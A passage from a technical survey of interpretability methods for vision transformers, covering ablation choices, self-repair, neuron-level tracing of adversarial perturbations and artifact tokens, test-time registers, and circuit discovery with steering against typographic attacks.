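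Averaging over images also makes the result ambiguous. An increase of 0.34% could mean a tiny loss of accuracy on every image or a large error on one image in several hundred. A head may also help on some images and harm others, so the effects cancel. For rare faults, the average over a whole dataset is close to useless, and the researcher needs the results for each image.

### Self-repair

In the example, the second head supplied 5 all along, whereas in self-repair, later components change what they do when an earlier one is removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of removing it. If a head adds 2 to the score of the correct word, removing it should lower the score by 2 if no other component changes. If the score falls by only 0.5, the rest of the network has made up the other 1.5. In Pythia-1B, a small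 language model, later components partly made up for the loss of many heads in the later layers.

One mechanism of self-repair is fairly well understood. GPT-2 Small has heads that copy a name to the output, and later heads that suppress whatever the model is about to predict. When researchers remove the copying heads, the later ones have less to suppress. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two of these suppressing heads explain 39% of the self-repair in this case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent self-repair is often the loss of suppression that was already present in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score and a later head responds by subtracting 2, for a net 3. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The sweep therefore underestimates how much the first head adds, even though no dormant backup has become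 active.

Researchers can look for real backups directly. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) first remove the heads already known to matter, then run the sweep again and rank the remaining components by how much their effect has grown. In the example with two heads of 5, the second head's effect would grow from nothing to the whole decision. Adding the components found this way to circuits worked better than adding comparable random ones in all eight models they tested besides GPT-2.

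Nearly all of this evidence comes from language models. For ViTs, the best sign of self-repair is the result on CLIP's neurons in the previous section, where accuracy fell much less when later components could change in response. If a debugger switches off a text-reading head, other heads may partly compensate for it.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

An ablation has to replace the head's output with something, because a network has no built-in value for an absent head. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a reference set of images. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another image, chosen at random. Optimal ablation uses the constant that lowers the model's performance the least.

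*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds the same large number to the residual stream whatever the input. Later layers have learned to depend on that number, so zeroing the head does great harm even though it carries no information about the input.

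The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose half the images have lettering. Head A outputs 10 for every image, while head B outputs +3 for images with lettering and −3 for images without. The table shows how far each replacement moves the output.

| Replacement | Head A (constant) | Head B (detects lettering) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 3 |
| Mean | 0 | 3 |
| Resample | 0 | 0 or 6, equally often |

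Zero ablation makes A look more important, although only B could cause a typographic error. Mean ablation and resampling both rank B higher. Resampling also causes larger disturbances than mean ablation, because it replaces one image's deviation from the average with another's. The typical (root-mean-square) change for B under resampling is $\sqrt{(0^2 + 6^2)/2} \approx 4.2$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the change under mean ablation.

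Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a large effect of this kind in real ViTs. They tested registers, the spare tokens that developers add to keep artifacts out of the patches, and replaced them after every layer. In a small DINOv3 model, zeroing the registers reduced ImageNet accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them with their averages gave 62.1%, and replacing them with registers from other images gave 62.0%. Accuracy in these tests depended on having typical values in those positions, but hardly on what the registers held for a particular image. Mean replacement can still detect content that matters. Applying it to the class token reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as zeroing.

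Other experiments found smaller differences. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) pruned neurons inside the attention heads of a ViT and found no significant difference between replacing them with zeros and with averages, while resampling did slightly more damage. These findings are probably compatible with the larger differences, since zero and the average are nearly the same replacement for a component whose output is usually close to zero. The choice also matters more when researchers keep a few components and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), results from the three methods differed by at most seven points when the researchers removed a transformer's important components. When they kept only those components, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampling. The figure was higher with zeros partly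 because they also removed the components that had worked against the prediction.

Bahador's sweep replaced each head's output with zeros, so some of the 0.34% in layer 6 may come from removing a constant that later layers depend on. A second sweep that used each head's average output instead would show how much.

### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Mean ablation still disturbs the network, and some layers may be more sensitive than others to any disturbance. To control for this, Kousar and Zia computed the change that mean ablation makes to a block's output, shuffled its entries, and applied the shuffled change at the same place. The shuffled change is exactly as large as the original but is unrelated to what the block computed. If it does as much damage as the real ablation, we can learn little about the block's content from the damage.

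They tested whole blocks, not heads, on 50,000 ImageNet images. In MambaVision, a model that mixes attention with another type of layer, removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost the same amount, 1.29 points. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary ViT, the effects of the real and shuffled changes differed significantly in seven of the 12 attention layers. The real ablation did more harm in five of these and the shuffled change in the other two, especially the first layer, where the shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and the real ablation by 1.4.

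So removing an attention layer from a standard ViT does measure something about its content, at least for many layers. This is less clear for single heads because their effects are much smaller. Bahador's study has no such control, and layer 6 may simply be more sensitive than layers 1 to 3.

### Removing groups, and testing on other images

Removing components together can reveal effects that removing them one at a time misses. When Kousar and Zia removed the six attention blocks of the smallest MambaVision model one at a time, the drops added up to about 3 points. Removing all six at once caused a drop of 20.6 points. Shuffled changes of the same size, applied so that the blocks' changes stayed aligned with each other, caused a drop of only 7.8 points, so most of the 20.6-point drop came from what the blocks jointly compute.

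Lin and colleagues removed each of the 144 heads in a Chinese version of CLIP in turn and measured how well the model found the right image for a caption. They multiplied a head's attention to the image patches by 0.1 rather than zeroing the head, which shifted most of its weight to the class token. The intact model scored 79.9. Removing one head raised the score to 81.1, while the most harmful removal lowered it by 3.7 points. With 144 candidates, the best removal will look good partly by luck. But removing every head whose individual removal had helped also raised the score on a separate test set from 81.1 to 82.6, a gain of 1.5 points compared with 2.6 on the images used to choose the heads.

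They then searched for better combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates candidate sets of heads and keeps the best. For the English ViT-B version of CLIP, the algorithm removed about 31% of the heads. On a retrieval benchmark, the model then ranked the right image first for 77.4% of captions of natural images, up from 74.8%. For captions of pictures of code, calculations and text, the share fell from 17.1% to 14.6%. The algorithm had chosen the heads using ordinary photographs, and some of the heads it removed may have been useful for other kinds of image. A repair selected this way needs testing on those other kinds too.

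An experiment that removes a group of heads also needs a control group. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) ranked heads by their measured effect on locating objects, removed the top ones cumulatively, and compared the result with removing equal numbers of low-ranked heads. Removing the top heads damaged localization far more. But removing the heads most important for classification also damaged it badly, even though the two groups had little overlap. The experiment therefore shows that the top heads are necessary for localization, but it doesn't show that localization is all they do.

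Accuracy on clean images can also hide a component's role under difficult conditions. In MambaVision, removing any one of three early blocks lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. When Kousar and Zia added noise to the images, removing these blocks lowered accuracy by up to 4.1 points more than the shuffled control did. Someone who pruned them based on the clean results would have made the model less robust without noticing.

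*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) measured how much each head in the first layer of a CLIP model trained to resist adversarial perturbations contributed to its robustness. It used Shapley values, which average a head's contribution over every order in which one could add the heads to the model. This handles redundancy better than a sweep does. In the example with two heads of 5, each would get half the credit instead of zero. The heads that contributed most to accuracy on attacked images attended mainly to blank white regions, while those that slightly reduced it attended to more meaningful content, much as heads in ordinary CLIP do. A developer who judged these heads by their attention maps would probably have removed the wrong ones. The paper also concludes that the robust heads work by suppressing detailed textures in favour of stable regions. The Shapley values support the ranking of the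 heads, but this explanation again rests largely on their attention maps.

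## Tracing adversarial perturbations and artifact tokens to individual neurons

Ablating a head shows how much a model depends on it, usually as an average over many images. To explain one kind of failure, a researcher can look for neurons whose activity differs between normal and abnormal cases. Adversarial perturbations suit this comparison because the clean and perturbed images look the same, so any difference inside the network must come from the attack. Artifact tokens suit it too because every affected image also contains normal tokens to compare them with.

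### How a perturbation grows from layer to layer

Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, compared 500 pairs of clean and perturbed images in a 12-layer ViT-Base. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and chose a random target image for each. Their attack, iterative gradient-based optimisation (IGO), made small, step-by-step changes to the pixels until the network's class token resembled the target's.

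Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Between the clean and perturbed class tokens, it was high in layers 0 to 2, declined gradually in layers 3 to 8, and fell sharply in layers 9 to 11, while similarity to the target image rose. Patch tokens followed the same pattern, with 80–100% of them having a similarity above 0.8 in the first three layers. The MLP blocks' outputs began to diverge in the middle layers, while the attention blocks' outputs diverged strongly only in the late layers.

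Part of this pattern follows from the set-up. The class token starts with the same value for every image, so it cannot differ much in the first layers, and the attack pushes the final class token towards another image. We would expect steady growth in between whenever a tiny change in the input has a large effect on the output, so it doesn't show which layer is responsible. The earlier divergence of the MLP blocks is more informative, because the attack's objective doesn't require it. It is also compatible with the small direct effect of MLP blocks in CLIP, since they can still have a large indirect effect through later layers.

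### NeuroShield-ViT

Islam and colleagues then looked for the neurons responsible. They scored neuron $j$ in layer $l$ by

$$I_j^l = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_{i,j}^l \, g_{i,j}^l$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation at patch $i$ and $g$ is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes. The product estimates how much the output would change if someone set the activation to zero. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every neuron, whereas an ablation sweep needs a separate run for each. The estimate is poor when the output doesn't change in proportion to the activation, and positive and negative values at different patches can cancel in the sum.

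For each pair of images, the method lists the most important neurons in the clean run and in the attacked run, then flags those that appear only on the attacked run's list. For example, if the top three neurons in a layer are {3, 8, 21} on the clean image and {3, 17, 40} on the attacked one, it flags 17 and 40. When the method listed the top 2% for each patch and combined the lists, few neurons were flagged in layers 0 to 2, but 60–70% were in the late layers, before a sharp drop at the end.

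The NeuroShield-ViT defence multiplies the activations of flagged neurons by a small coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, an activation of 2.0 in neuron 17 becomes 0.2. Neuron 3 is on both lists, so the defence does not change its activation, even if the attack doubled it. The defence also does not restore the activations of neurons 8 and 21, which became less important under attack. The list of flagged neurons comes from a calibration set of image pairs, and the same damping applies to clean images, where it can do harm.

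The main experiments used 50 calibration pairs, the top 0.5% of neurons and a coefficient of 0.1. Besides IGO, Islam and colleagues tested two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, by a fixed amount $\epsilon$, in the direction that increases the model's error:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind, bringing the image back within a set distance of the original after each one. PGD-20 takes 20 steps and PGD-100 takes 100. The table shows percentage accuracy without and with the defence. DeiT is a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

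| Model and dataset | Clean | FGSM | IGO | PGD-20 | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet (100 classes) | 88.0 → 85.7 | 68.0 → 72.3 | 0.0 → 71.6 | 20.2 → 70.3 | 11.7 → 71.3 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet (100 classes) | 81.5 → 71.0 | 54.2 → 53.2 | 0.0 → 24.0 | 11.3 → 40.7 | 1.0 → 33.0 |
| DeiT-B, ImageNet (100 classes) | 79.0 → 72.7 | 68.0 → 68.0 | 2.4 → 64.3 | 24.1 → 44.2 | 10.0 → 52.3 |
| DeiT-S, ImageNet (100 classes) | 84.7 → 78.1 | 62.0 → 62.0 | 0.0 → 62.7 | 10.1 → 60.3 | 6.2 → 60.4 |
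| ViT-B, Imagenette | 85.2 → 84.5 | 53.6 → 60.0 | 0.0 → 77.8 | 23.4 → 62.2 | 15.6 → 72.3 |

The 77.8% in the paper's abstract is ViT-B's accuracy on Imagenette under IGO, the highest under attack in the table. The smaller ViT-S gained much less and lost 10.5 points on clean ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the defence raised ViT-B's accuracy under PGD-100 from 23% to 50%.

Two established defences did worse on ViT-B. Adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, reached 5.0% under IGO on ImageNet and 8.0% on Imagenette. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to the input when the model classifies it, reached 45.8% and 46.0%. Under PGD-100, the figures were 27.5% and 29.0% for adversarial training and 45.9% and 40.4% for smoothing. The comparison with adversarial training is weak because the researchers trained on only the 200 calibration pairs, whereas the method normally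 uses a full training set. NeuroShield-ViT's ImageNet figures under PGD-100 (20.2% and 70.3%) repeat the PGD-20 results from the main table, though this makes little difference to the comparison.

### The missing attack on the defended model

The paper doesn't describe an adaptive attack, although an attacker could run PGD on the network with the damping already in place. Existing techniques would be enough, since multiplying an activation by 0.1 doesn't stop gradients from passing through it. The results therefore show only that the defence works against images made for the original network, which is a much easier test.

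With the defence, ViT-B's accuracy on Imagenette was 60.0% under FGSM, a one-step attack, and 72.3% under PGD-100, which is normally far stronger. This is a warning sign, because PGD-100 should have done more damage if the attacks had used the defended model's gradients. The reversal makes sense if the images came from attacks on the original network, because a perturbation refined over 100 steps may depend on details of that network that the damping changes. Islam and colleagues suggest that their method may mask gradients, making them less useful to an attacker without removing the weakness, but they mention this only to explain the FGSM results.

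The same explanation may account for their finding that damping flagged neurons in only the first layer gave high accuracy, while damping them in only the late layers left accuracy near zero. They conclude that the early neurons start a cascade, which the defence stops. But any change to the first layer also alters the input to every later layer, and might disrupt a finely tuned perturbation regardless of which neurons it affected. Damping the same number of random neurons, or making a random change of the same size, would help distinguish the two explanations, but they report neither control. Patching the flagged neurons' clean activations into the attacked run would test their role more directly.

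Each test set had only 200 images, which gives a margin of error of roughly six points either way at an accuracy of about 70%. The rise from 0% to 71.6% is far larger than that, but many smaller differences are unreliable. The choice of settings is a bigger concern. In a search over calibration set size, the share of neurons flagged and the coefficient, ViT-B's accuracy ranged from 16% to 74%. With all the calibration data and the top 2% of neurons, silencing the flagged neurons completely gave 28%, while halving their activations gave 74%. The paper also doesn't report how much PGD was allowed to change the pixels, so its results are hard to compare with those of other defences.

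Islam and colleagues concede that relying on neurons identified in advance may limit the defence against new types of attack. In their test across classes, using neurons flagged on Imagenette raised accuracy on the 100-class ImageNet subset from 0% to 71.0% under IGO and from 11.7% to 60.0% under PGD-100. However, both datasets come from ImageNet, and the attacks were of the same known types. No later evaluation of NeuroShield-ViT seems to have appeared.

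Results on ordinary image corruptions give some reason to doubt that such repairs transfer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) retrained a ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy images. Despite the title, they used no adversarial perturbations. Training on heavy blur raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones, and training on noise did not help with blur. When they applied the final classifier to the class token at each layer, the correct class emerged earlier in the retrained models. But sparse autoencoder features of clean and blurred images were about as similar after retraining as before, so comparing features alone would not have revealed the improvement.

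### Register neurons

The evidence for a neuron-level cause is much stronger for artifact tokens than for adversarial perturbations. Darcet and colleagues remove these high-norm tokens by adding registers, but this requires training each model from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* traces the artifacts to a few MLP neurons and moves them out of the image tokens in an already trained model.

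The researchers ran 1,000 images through the ViT-B/16 version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and recorded the largest patch norm after every attention and MLP block. It jumped after the MLP block of layer 6, and the class token's heavy attention to those patches began only afterwards. They then compared the average activation of every neuron in that block on the most extreme patch and on a random normal one. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the extreme patches, and these neurons were active at all the outlier positions in an image. The paper calls them register neurons, and finds them as follows:

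1. Mark every patch whose norm exceeds a threshold (75 for this model) as an outlier.
2. For each MLP neuron in the layers before the outliers appear, average its activation at the outlier positions over many images.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten for this model).

To test whether these neurons create the outliers or are only active there, the researchers tried to move the outliers. For each register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a token of their choice and set its activation on every other token to zero. If a neuron's activations on four patches are 0.2, 9, 0.1 and 7, the edit sets its activation to 9 on the chosen token and zero on all others. The large norm and the class token's attention moved to the chosen patch, and the researchers could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

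Applying the same edit to equally many random neurons had little effect. Giving the random neurons the register neurons' high activations didn't help either. This second control is more convincing because it shows that high activation isn't enough and that what the neuron writes into the residual stream also matters. Unlike random neurons, register neurons have large output weights in the same few dimensions. The method also worked on the large version of DINOv2, where the outliers appeared after the MLP block of layer 17 and the researchers edited 45 neurons.

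### Moving the artifacts out of the image

To fix the artifacts, the researchers add one extra token, initially all zeros, and move the register neurons' activity into this "test-time register". The table compares it with trained registers in the large DINOv2. Object discovery is the percentage of images in which an algorithm correctly locates an object from the model's features, without labels.

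| Task | No registers | Trained registers | Test-time register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Segmentation, ADE20k (higher is better) | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Object discovery, COCO 20k (%) | 25.4 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The test-time register provides nearly all the benefit for object discovery without any training. Gains on the other tasks are small, and OpenCLIP barely improved even on object discovery (30.8% to 30.9% on VOC 2007). Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. The score for how well its attention maps overlap with the outlines of objects rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but the share of pixels classified correctly fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

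The repair also makes vision-language models easier to inspect. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a test-time register removed the artifacts from the language model's attention to the image, while the average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) similarly reports that removing an attention sink (a token that attracts attention regardless of its content) changed the attention map but hardly changed the answers. A cleaner map can therefore help a person debug the model, or improve a program that uses the map to crop images, without making the model's answers better.

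The researchers also used a text-recognition program to locate misleading text in about 1,000 images, then moved the outliers onto those patches. This cut the success rate of typographic attacks on OpenAI's CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the text with its average colour worked just as well, cutting the rate to 7.6%. The experiment is evidence that a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier, but the method offers little as a defence because anyone who has located the text can simply cover it.

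Other researchers have since adapted the method. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (2026) applies the search to image generation and replaces the fixed norm threshold with one based on the median and spread of the norms. *YARD* (2026) uses test-time registers to reduce hallucination in vision-language models. A register keeps the general content of an image but loses fine detail, so it can serve as a deliberately degraded view to contrast with the full image. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes test-time registers as performing comparably to trained ones.

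### Why deleting the large activations does harm

Simply switching off the register neurons in OpenCLIP lowered zero-shot accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers restored all of the lost accuracy by giving each later attention head one extra key and value, averaged from a test-time register over 1,000 images. These values were the same for every image, so classification apparently needs something to absorb attention but doesn't need it to hold information about the particular image. Parodi and colleagues' result with averaged registers also suggests this.

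Registers do hold such information. A linear probe on DINOv2's test-time register classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a central patch. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a network to reconstruct images from trained registers alone. The network recovered some colour and texture but lost most objects and layout. When they kept an image's patches and swapped in registers from a recoloured version, the reconstruction's average colour moved about halfway towards the new one. As with any probe, these results don't show that the classifier uses the information.

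Removing the outlier tokens themselves doesn't work well either. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) found only two or three tokens with massive norms per image, but removing them caused other tokens to become massive in their place, which is a clear case of backup in a ViT.

The large activations may also help protect the model against attacks. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the four largest entries in a small ViT's internal vectors to zero. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from 39.8% to 21.9%. When four random entries were zeroed instead, these figures were 71.7% and 38.8%.

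Their explanation is geometric. A neuron with weights $w$ and constant $b$ switches on or off where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, and the distance of an input $x$ from that boundary is

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

For a neuron with weight vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and bias $b = 0$, the input (0.5, 0.5) lies 0.7 from the boundary. Raising the input's first entry to 50 increases the distance to 30.4, so a small perturbation can no longer switch the neuron. Consistent with this, zeroing the largest entries increased the number of boundaries near each image from about 48 to 62. The derivation assumes neurons that output exactly zero on one side of the boundary, whereas ViTs generally use a smoother activation function. A ViT also rescales each token before its MLP neurons process it, which would shrink the distances.

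The random control is weaker than it appears because removing four ordinary entries, which are far smaller than the four largest, disturbs the network much less. Fahradyan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which zeroing massive activations did serious damage but replacing them with their averages did almost none. The loss of robustness may therefore come from removing a constant the network depends on. A test-time register moves the large activations instead of removing them, but its developers did not test whether the model remains as robust to pixel perturbations.

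### How far the diagnosis extends

Register neurons explain how the large norms arise when the model runs, but not why training produces such neurons. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, a reproduction of Darcet and colleagues' work, confirmed that registers remove the artifacts in the largest DINOv2, but found that the problem doesn't depend on size alone. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger version, while the small DINOv2 had none. In the large DINOv2, some patches attracted heavy attention without having a large norm in the final layer. The choice of layer may partly explain this, because the outlier norms in that model fall at the last layer. The search for register neurons used the layer before it for that reason.

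The definition of an outlier affects other results too. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on registers and on outliers in two versions of the small DINOv2. Removing the five most active register features reduced the similarity of the model's representations to the originals by 48.17%, compared with 0.31% for outlier features. The paper concludes that register features are about 150 times as important. But it defined outliers as the 2.37% of patches with the largest norms, in a model where the reproduction found no real artifacts, and looked at only one layer. Removing the five least active register features also had nearly the same effect (47.05%), so the drop is weak evidence of which features matter.

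In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue that large norms are a symptom of a broader problem. The patch most similar to the class token fell inside the labelled object's bounding box 68.4% of the time for a ResNet, but only 42.7% for a ViT. Adding registers removed the large norms, but the rate was still only 41.5%. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, has no high-norm tokens, yet its ViT version scored only 45.3%.

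Shi and colleagues argue that a ViT trained with one label per image learns to spread information about the object into the many background patches, because attention can move information between any two patches. As their explanation predicts, restricting attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller ViT raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8%, but it also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Hiding the half of the patches most similar to the class token barely affected accuracy, so a patch's similarity to the class token was poor evidence that the model needed it. Their remedy changes how the class token gathers information during pretraining, so, unlike a test-time register, it cannot repair a model that has already been trained.

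## Finding circuits by swapping activations

A developer who knows which component is involved in a fault may still not know what to change. A head that reads text may pass a word to two later layers, one that wrongly uses it to name the object and another that uses it harmlessly. Removing the head stops both uses. To repair only the connection that carries the error, the developer has to find out which components send information to which.

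Most earlier circuits for vision models consisted of neurons or features. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) searches for a path of MLP neurons from input to output that strongly influences the prediction, and finds that images of the same category share such paths. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) builds circuits of neurons for individual visual concepts and tests them by ablation. For transformers, it measures the drop in accuracy, because layer normalisation can hide a drop in the class score even when the prediction changes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* connects sparse autoencoder features instead, which makes it easier to describe what each feature contributes to the next. In one of its circuits, a layer 3 feature for the bottom of the image and another for objects combine into a layer 4 feature for background at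 the bottom.

Żukowska and colleagues argue that neuron-based circuits show what information a model encodes but not how that information moves through the model. Their method, Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), searches for the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that a model needs for a particular behaviour.

### The model as a graph

Vi-CD represents the model as a graph whose nodes are the image tokens, every attention head and MLP block, and the class scores. Every component reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so each can connect to every later one. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change what one component receives from another without changing the rest of its input.

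This requires two versions of an image, $x$ with the object and $\tilde{x}$ without it. If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds to the stream for image $x$, the input to a later component $v$ becomes

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the circuit includes the connection from $u$ to $v$, and 0 if it does not. Suppose an MLP block receives 3 from head A and 2 from head B when the photograph shows a zebra, and 1 and 0 when it does not. If the circuit includes only the connection from A, the block receives 3 + 0 = 3 instead of 5. Head B can still send its full output to other components.

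The number of connections grows quickly with model size. GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads like ViT-Base, has 32,491 if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs. Vi-CD merges the inputs of all the heads in a layer into one node, which leaves about 2,000 connections. As a result, a circuit shows which head sends information to a layer, but not which of that layer's heads use it.

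### Testing connections one by one

The pruning procedure comes from ACDC, a method for language models that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. Vi-CD adapts it to find the circuit for a class as follows:

1. Take 128 images that the model classifies correctly, each with a copy in which generated background replaces the object.
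2. Start with every connection intact.
3. Replace what one connection carries with its value for the copy, and measure how much the score of the correct class falls.
4. If the fall is below a threshold, leave the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the connection.
5. After testing the connections, measure how accurately the model classifies the images with only the surviving ones intact.

Step 4 handles redundancy differently from an ablation sweep because it tests each connection in a model that has already lost some connections. In the earlier example, two heads each supply 5 to a decision that needs 4. Vi-CD removes the connection from whichever head it tests first, then keeps the connection from the other because the decision now depends on it. The resulting circuit contains one working route, but the order of the tests determines which one.

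The choice of image pairs limits what the method can find. Both versions of an image have the same background, so a connection that carries only background information shows no difference between them, and Vi-CD prunes it. Żukowska and colleagues do this on purpose because they want circuits that recognise the object, but a class circuit would probably not reveal that a model classifies birds by the water behind them. To trace that fault, a researcher would need pairs that keep the bird and change the background.

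### Faster approximations

Vi-CD must run the model at least once for each connection it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, tested on language models, estimates the effects of all connections from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $L$ is the loss, the estimated effect of replacing the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

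$$\Delta L \approx \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_v L(x)$$

where $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient with respect to the input of $v$. Like the neuron scores in NeuroShield-ViT, this estimate can fail badly when the effect is not proportional to the change. Suppose a connection carries 10 for the original and 0 for the copy, and the class score rises with this value up to 5 and then stays flat. Replacing 10 with 0 lowers the score by 5. But at 10 the gradient is zero, so EAP estimates no effect at all.

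*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs, a method called EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). With five points in the example, the gradient is 1 at 2 and 4, and 0 at 6, 8 and 10. The average is 0.4, so the estimated fall is 10 × 0.4 = 4, close to the true 5.

In language models, the approximations work better than their accuracy would suggest. On one small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between EAP's estimates and the true effects ($R^2$ = 0.27), yet EAP recovered known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. They recommend running EAP first, then ACDC on the remaining connections. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's on six tasks, although circuits based on real activation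 patching were clearly better on two. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the estimates.

In vision transformers the gap was much larger. On a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits kept near-perfect accuracy on their own class with roughly 200 connections, fewer than 10% of the total. The next-best method, EAP-IG, needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing connections at random. Results on OpenCLIP followed the same pattern. All the methods used the same simplified graph, which makes the comparison fairer. But Żukowska and colleagues do not report the combination that Syed and colleagues recommend, which might achieve similar results with fewer runs.

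### What the accuracy of a circuit measures

Vi-CD counts a circuit as faithful if the model still classifies images of the target class correctly when only the circuit's connections carry their original values. If the target class is "zebra", a circuit that made the model predict "zebra" for every image would also pass, so the test does not show that the circuit distinguishes zebras from anything else.

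Żukowska and colleagues provide some evidence on this point. When they merged the circuits of two classes, the merged circuit could tell images of the two classes apart without further training. Circuits for similar classes also shared more connections. The Pembroke corgi circuit overlapped most with those of other dogs, and the revolver circuit with those of rifles.

A small circuit also does not work entirely alone, because the other 90% of connections still carry information about the background, some of which may help the model recognise the class. This help cannot account for most of the accuracy, since random circuits of the same size had it too and did much worse. Still, the score depends on both the circuit and the particular replacement used. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that existing scores are highly sensitive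 to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

A faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Hanna and colleagues point out that it may reproduce good performance while leaving out components that work against the right answer. Those components may matter most for debugging.

### Steering against typographic attacks

To find the circuit behind a typographic attack, Żukowska and colleagues reversed the roles of the images, so that the original was a photograph with a misleading word pasted on it and the copy was the same photograph without the word. Vi-CD kept the connections that the model needed to give the wrong answer. The researchers tried 29 words on OpenCLIP and used 13 that often fooled it. With large text, "orange" fooled the model on 56.5% of images and "projectile" on none.

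The repair, called steering, weakens the effect of the text in the circuit without switching anything off completely. For each component in the circuit and each patch, the researchers averaged the difference between the outputs with and without text, after scaling the outputs to the same length. This gives a direction $v$ that represents the text. When the model processes a new image, they change the output $h$ to

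$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the steering strength (the paper adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero). If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, then $c = 3$, and steering with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0, 4)$. An output of $(-3, 4)$ stays as it is because it points away from the text direction.

The table shows average percentages before and after steering, for three styles of text.

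| Style | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The paper reports results at the steering strength that reduces attack success by 90%, so the size of that fall is partly a matter of choice. For large text, the attack lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 34.7%, and steering recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 points lost. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. For text along the border, it fell by 7.2 points, which is a considerable loss because most users will give the model ordinary photographs.

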